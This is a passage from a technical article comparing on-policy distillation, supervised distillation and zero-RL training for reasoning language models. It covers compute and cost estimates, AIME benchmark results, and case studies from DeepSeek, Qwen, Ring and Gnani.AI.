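where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ is the student. The score does the same job as the advantage in GRPO. It is positive if the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does, and negative if it finds it less probable. Averaged over text that the student writes, $-a_t$ is the KL divergence between the two models, which training reduces.

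Suppose the student is expanding $(x+3)^2$ and has written "$x^2+$". It gives a probability of 0.5 to "6", which would begin the correct term $6x$, and 0.5 to "9", which would skip that term. The teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. If the student writes "9", the token's score is $\log(0.02/0.5)\approx-3.2$, and if it writes "6", the score is about +0.7. Under GRPO, if two of eight rollouts were correct, every token in a wrong rollout would get −0.58, including the correct algebra before the mistake.

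A teacher can also provide a training signal on problems that the student fails in every rollout, where GRPO provides none. The teacher scores each failed response token by token, and one response per problem is enough. This difference illustrates Ord's argument that a reward carries little information.

On-policy distillation takes less compute overall than GRPO because the student needs far fewer tokens to learn the same thing, even though each token takes more compute. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, generation and the update together take 8 FLOP per student parameter, and scoring takes 2 per teacher parameter, for a total of 128 billion FLOP per token. GRPO takes 12 FLOP per student parameter, or 96 billion per token.

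Fixed traces from a teacher have a different weakness. They contain only situations the teacher got into, and the student soon gets into others. If a student has a 0.1% chance per token of writing something the teacher never would, its chance of finishing a 10,000-token response without doing so is only about 1 in 22,000. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post that summarises a paper on the method's failures, gives this as the main reason to train on the student's own text. In practice the problem is milder than the arithmetic suggests, because a reasoning model's traces show it recovering from its own mistakes, and the student can learn to do the same.

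### Zero RL and distillation from the same base model

DeepSeek ran its comparison on Qwen2.5-32B. The zero RL run used R1-Zero's batch size and initial length limit. For distillation, DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model for two to three epochs on about 805,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1. The table also includes Ant Group's comparison and one for a much smaller model.

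| Base model | Teacher | AIME 2024, zero RL (%) | AIME 2024, distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Ling-2.5-flash, 104 billion | Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | 71.2 | 86.2 |

The first row is the least reliable because the two methods started from different base models. The zero RL score comes from Open-Reasoner-Zero, while DeepSeek distilled into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pre-training. In the other rows, both methods started from the same weights, so any test problems the base model had memorised would have helped both. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the mathematics in the fine-tuning data came only from competitions held before 2023, so the traces shouldn't have contained the test answers.

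DeepSeek's distillation probably used less compute as well. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two to three epochs takes about 1.7 to $2.5\times10^{21}$ FLOP. If the zero RL run sampled 6.1 million responses, as estimated earlier, and they averaged 4,000 tokens, it needed about $9.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly four to six times as much. RL also uses GPUs less efficiently, so the difference in GPU-hours would be larger. This comparison excludes the compute used to train R1.

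On the 104-billion-parameter model, distillation beat first-stage zero RL by 12 to 15 points on all six tests that Tang and colleagues report for both. On the 2026 AIME, for example, the scores were 78.0% and 65.3%. The comparison slightly favours distillation, because the zero RL model did not go through the later stages of Ring's training. After training on its own filtered traces, the trillion-parameter model scored 3.2 points higher on the 2024 AIME. A similar gain for the 104-billion-parameter model would have closed only about a fifth of the 15-point gap.

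The quality of the traces also matters. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 of Ring's traces and got 78.4%, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's version, which used eight times as many examples. They credit the numbered steps in Ring's traces. But the experiment doesn't show that the format made the difference, because only about 395,000 of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and Ring was better at mathematics than R1.

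### RL after distillation

A distilled model can still improve through RL. ProRL started from the 1.5-billion-parameter student that scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, and by the end of ProRL v2 the model had reached 49.6%. Zero RL on a model of the same size had reached 3.5%. After distillation, the student produced enough correct answers for RL to reinforce.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, compared RL with on-policy distillation as the next step after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a teacher's responses. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used only mathematics and code.

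| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL with a tenth of the GPU-hours. The RL model had already learned to reason from a teacher, so the result shows how to finish training a distilled model, though it is often quoted as a comparison with RL from scratch. The GPU-hours also exclude the teacher, which had 32 billion or 235 billion parameters and had itself been trained with RL.

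Yang and colleagues also say that on-policy distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. Their evidence is that distillation raised pass@64 from 90.0% to 93.3% on one AIME test and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other, while RL left both scores unchanged. Each gain is one problem out of 30, so the scores support the claim only weakly.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses a Thinking Machines Lab post about training Qwen3-8B-Base as a case study. The lab fine-tuned the model on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The lab extrapolated that reaching 70% through fine-tuning alone would have taken around 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure excludes the compute needed to generate the fine-tuning data. Both figures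 assume that the fine-tuning trend continues to 2 million prompts, which the lab didn't test.

Another of its experiments helps explain where RL's compute goes. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on a set of mathematics problems, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model, so the teacher differed from the student only in what RL had brought out. *On Policy Distillation* reports that the method takes 50 to 100 times less compute than RL. If that figure holds here, most of an RL run's compute goes into finding good solutions, and little into teaching the model to write them. Distillation can skip that search only after someone has done it to train a teacher.

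*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the same range for on-policy self-distillation, so the two figures may have a common origin. It also reports 7 to 10 times fewer updates than GRPO. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Cursor's inserted reminders work this way. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* proposes the method as an alternative to RL. Self-distillation doesn't require a stronger model, but it usually still requires solutions.

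### Where on-policy distillation fails

The teacher's scores become less reliable as responses get longer. If the student makes an early mistake, the teacher has to judge how to continue text it would not have written, and its probabilities may be a poor guide to recovering. *On Policy Distillation* describes the token-level signal as surprisingly brittle on long tasks for similar reasons. In the Apple study *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues also consider it unclear when the signal helps and when it hurts.

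Training only on the beginning of each response gets around the problem with little compute. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the first 256 tokens, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. In 2.4 GPU-hours, the student's MATH-500 score rose from 20.1% to 50.0%, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 0 to 6.3%. But its GPQA score fell from 11.2% to 1.0%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so the student, which got no practice at finishing responses from this training, was probably failing to give a usable answer.

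On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide, and it is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer. This limits most laboratories to open-weight teachers, often from the same family as the student.

### A budget for a small laboratory

Suppose a lab wants to turn an 8-billion-parameter base model into a reasoning model. It plans to collect 100,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each, 1 billion tokens in total, and train on them three times. A GPU rents for $2 an hour, and an open-weight teacher of R1's size is available for free.

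DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create its 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, or about 1,160 GPU-hours per billion tokens. This is a realistic figure for sampling, and it should include responses that DeepSeek generated and then discarded. It also covers examples unrelated to reasoning, but these made up only about 6% of the tokens.

Fine-tuning takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

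$$6\times(8\times10^9)\times(3\times10^9)\approx1.4\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

An H100 running at 30% of its peak would need about 135 hours for this.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 1 billion tokens from the teacher | 1,160 | 2,320 |
| Fine-tuning the student | 135 | 270 |
| Total for distillation | 1,295 | 2,590 |
| RL run on Qwen3-8B, for comparison | 17,920 | 35,840 |

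Distillation takes about one-fourteenth as many GPU-hours as RL. The estimate is rough, since traces of 10,000 tokens are slower to generate than DeepSeek's shorter ones and attention adds to the compute needed to train on them. Even if generation and training both took twice as many GPU-hours, distillation would need about a seventh as many as RL. Qwen's RL run also started from a distilled model, and a run from a base model might need more steps. Adding 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation would bring the total to about 3,100, still around a sixth of the RL run's.

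Most of the budget goes to sampling, so a laboratory that can use published traces pays only for the fine-tuning, about 270 dollars. Fine-tuning is also easier to run because it needs no checker or separate software for generating rollouts. It therefore avoids the mismatch between the rollout and training programs that made Ring's early runs collapse.

Distillation saves less compute if the laboratory has to train the teacher itself. DeepSeek spent 147,000 GPU-hours on R1 after pre-training. Distillation saves about 16,600 GPU-hours per student compared with the RL run, so the savings would exceed the compute spent on such a teacher only with the ninth student, even without counting pre-training. Training a teacher therefore suits a company that releases a whole family of models. Yang and colleagues put only their largest Qwen3 models through the full sequence of training and distilled six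 smaller ones from them. A laboratory that wants a single model benefits from distillation mostly because somebody else has already trained the teacher.

### The case for starting from a base model

Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can't produce the first one. In the comparisons above, the students approached their teachers but did not pass them. The 104-billion-parameter Ring model came within 3 to 7 points of the trillion-parameter model's first-stage scores, depending on the test. The released Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 81.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 85.7% for the largest one. Tang and colleagues argue that distillation only transfers existing knowledge, and that large models contain much more knowledge that only further exploration can bring out.

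This is a strong argument for RL but a weaker one for zero RL, since a frontier laboratory can start RL from its own examples. DeepSeek did so for R1 with a few thousand examples. Yang and colleagues prepared their largest models with reasoning from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen model. They used few examples and few training steps to avoid limiting what RL could find. RL then raised Qwen3-235B-A22B from 70.1% to 85.1% on the 2024 AIME in 170 steps, using only 3,995 problems. Ring didn't need to start from nothing either, because several stronger reasoning models already existed when Tang and colleagues published it.

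Copying requires a source of examples, however, and R1-Zero showed that RL can produce long reasoning without human demonstrations. This matters most for problems that no existing model handles well. A laboratory can run RL on such problems if it can check the answers, even if nobody can show the model how to reach them.

A model trained with zero RL also avoids inheriting a teacher's habits. Students trained on R1's traces, for example, learn the conversational tone that DeepSeek engineered for R1 as well as the mathematics. They can also pick up the length of a teacher's reasoning. In an experiment described in LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student trained by on-policy distillation, with no reward for the task, learned its teacher's shorter reasoning and kept its accuracy. This is useful if the laboratory likes the teacher's style, but a student can just as easily learn padding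 or confident mistakes.

Licences can matter more than style. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets others train on R1's output. Several companies with closed models forbid customers to use the models' output to build competing models, and some show users only a summary of the reasoning. A laboratory avoids both restrictions if it trains its own base model on problems with known answers.

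The remaining reason to start from the base model is to find out which behaviors RL itself produces. If a model has already been trained on hundreds of thousands of R1's solutions, researchers can't tell whether RL produced its habit of checking results or only made an imitated habit more frequent. With zero RL, they can compare the trained model with a base model that wasn't fine-tuned on such solutions. The comparison is less clean if the base model's mid-training data included solutions written by stronger models.

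These reasons apply to fairly few projects. For a small model in mathematics or code, where good open teachers exist, distillation is the better starting point, and RL is worth adding mainly once the student has learned what it can from the teacher. Zero RL makes more sense for a very large model, a domain without a teacher, or an experiment about RL itself.

### What open developers did in 2026

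Ring was the largest published zero RL run of the year. Other developers started from models that had already been trained much further. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, and Rastogi and colleagues started from GPT-OSS-20B.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* that rewards for whole responses are most useful on a model strong enough to discover better behaviour, while a teacher's token-by-token signal is better for compressing that behaviour into another model. A laboratory with few checked problems would therefore use them for RL on the larger model and teach the smaller one by distillation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Ant Group had all followed roughly this pattern.

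Training software has made the methods easier to combine. In July 2026, LMSYS added on-policy distillation to Miles, an RL training framework, where it can be used alone or with GRPO or PPO. LMSYS tested it with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on one machine with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, a report cited in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), also combined RL with on-policy distillation in several domains.

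In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail where the compute went. Their company, Gnani.AI, adapted NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano base model to eight Indian languages. The model has about 32 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion per token.

| Stage | H200 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 35,100 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 |
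| RL | 763 |

RL took less than a twentieth of the time spent on supervised fine-tuning, and about 1.4% of the recorded total. The table leaves out discarded runs, retries and experiments, so it understates the time each stage took. The released model had only 40 steps of RL, but these improved its performance in mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following.

Those 40 steps also made the model worse at answering in the language of the question. None of the rewards required it to do so, and on tests where it had to extract answers from Indian-language text, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Raj and colleagues fixed this in an unreleased version by adding a reward for using the right language. When they then trained that version with a language model as judge, its knowledge and coding improved, but it began to wrap short answers in full sentences and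 often failed to translate into English when asked.

They repaired this with on-policy distillation, using the checkpoint from before the judge's training as the teacher. Probabilities for the full 163,072-token vocabulary would take 1.6 billion numbers for a 10,000-token response, so they used only those for the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position. The student recovered 81% of what it had lost across six tests, although its roughly 30,000 training prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On extracting answers from a text, distillation recovered 84% of the loss, while averaging the weights of the two checkpoints recovered 41%. The student kept most of its gains in code and mathematics but lost 2.6 points on IFEval and 4.8 on school mathematics in Indian languages.
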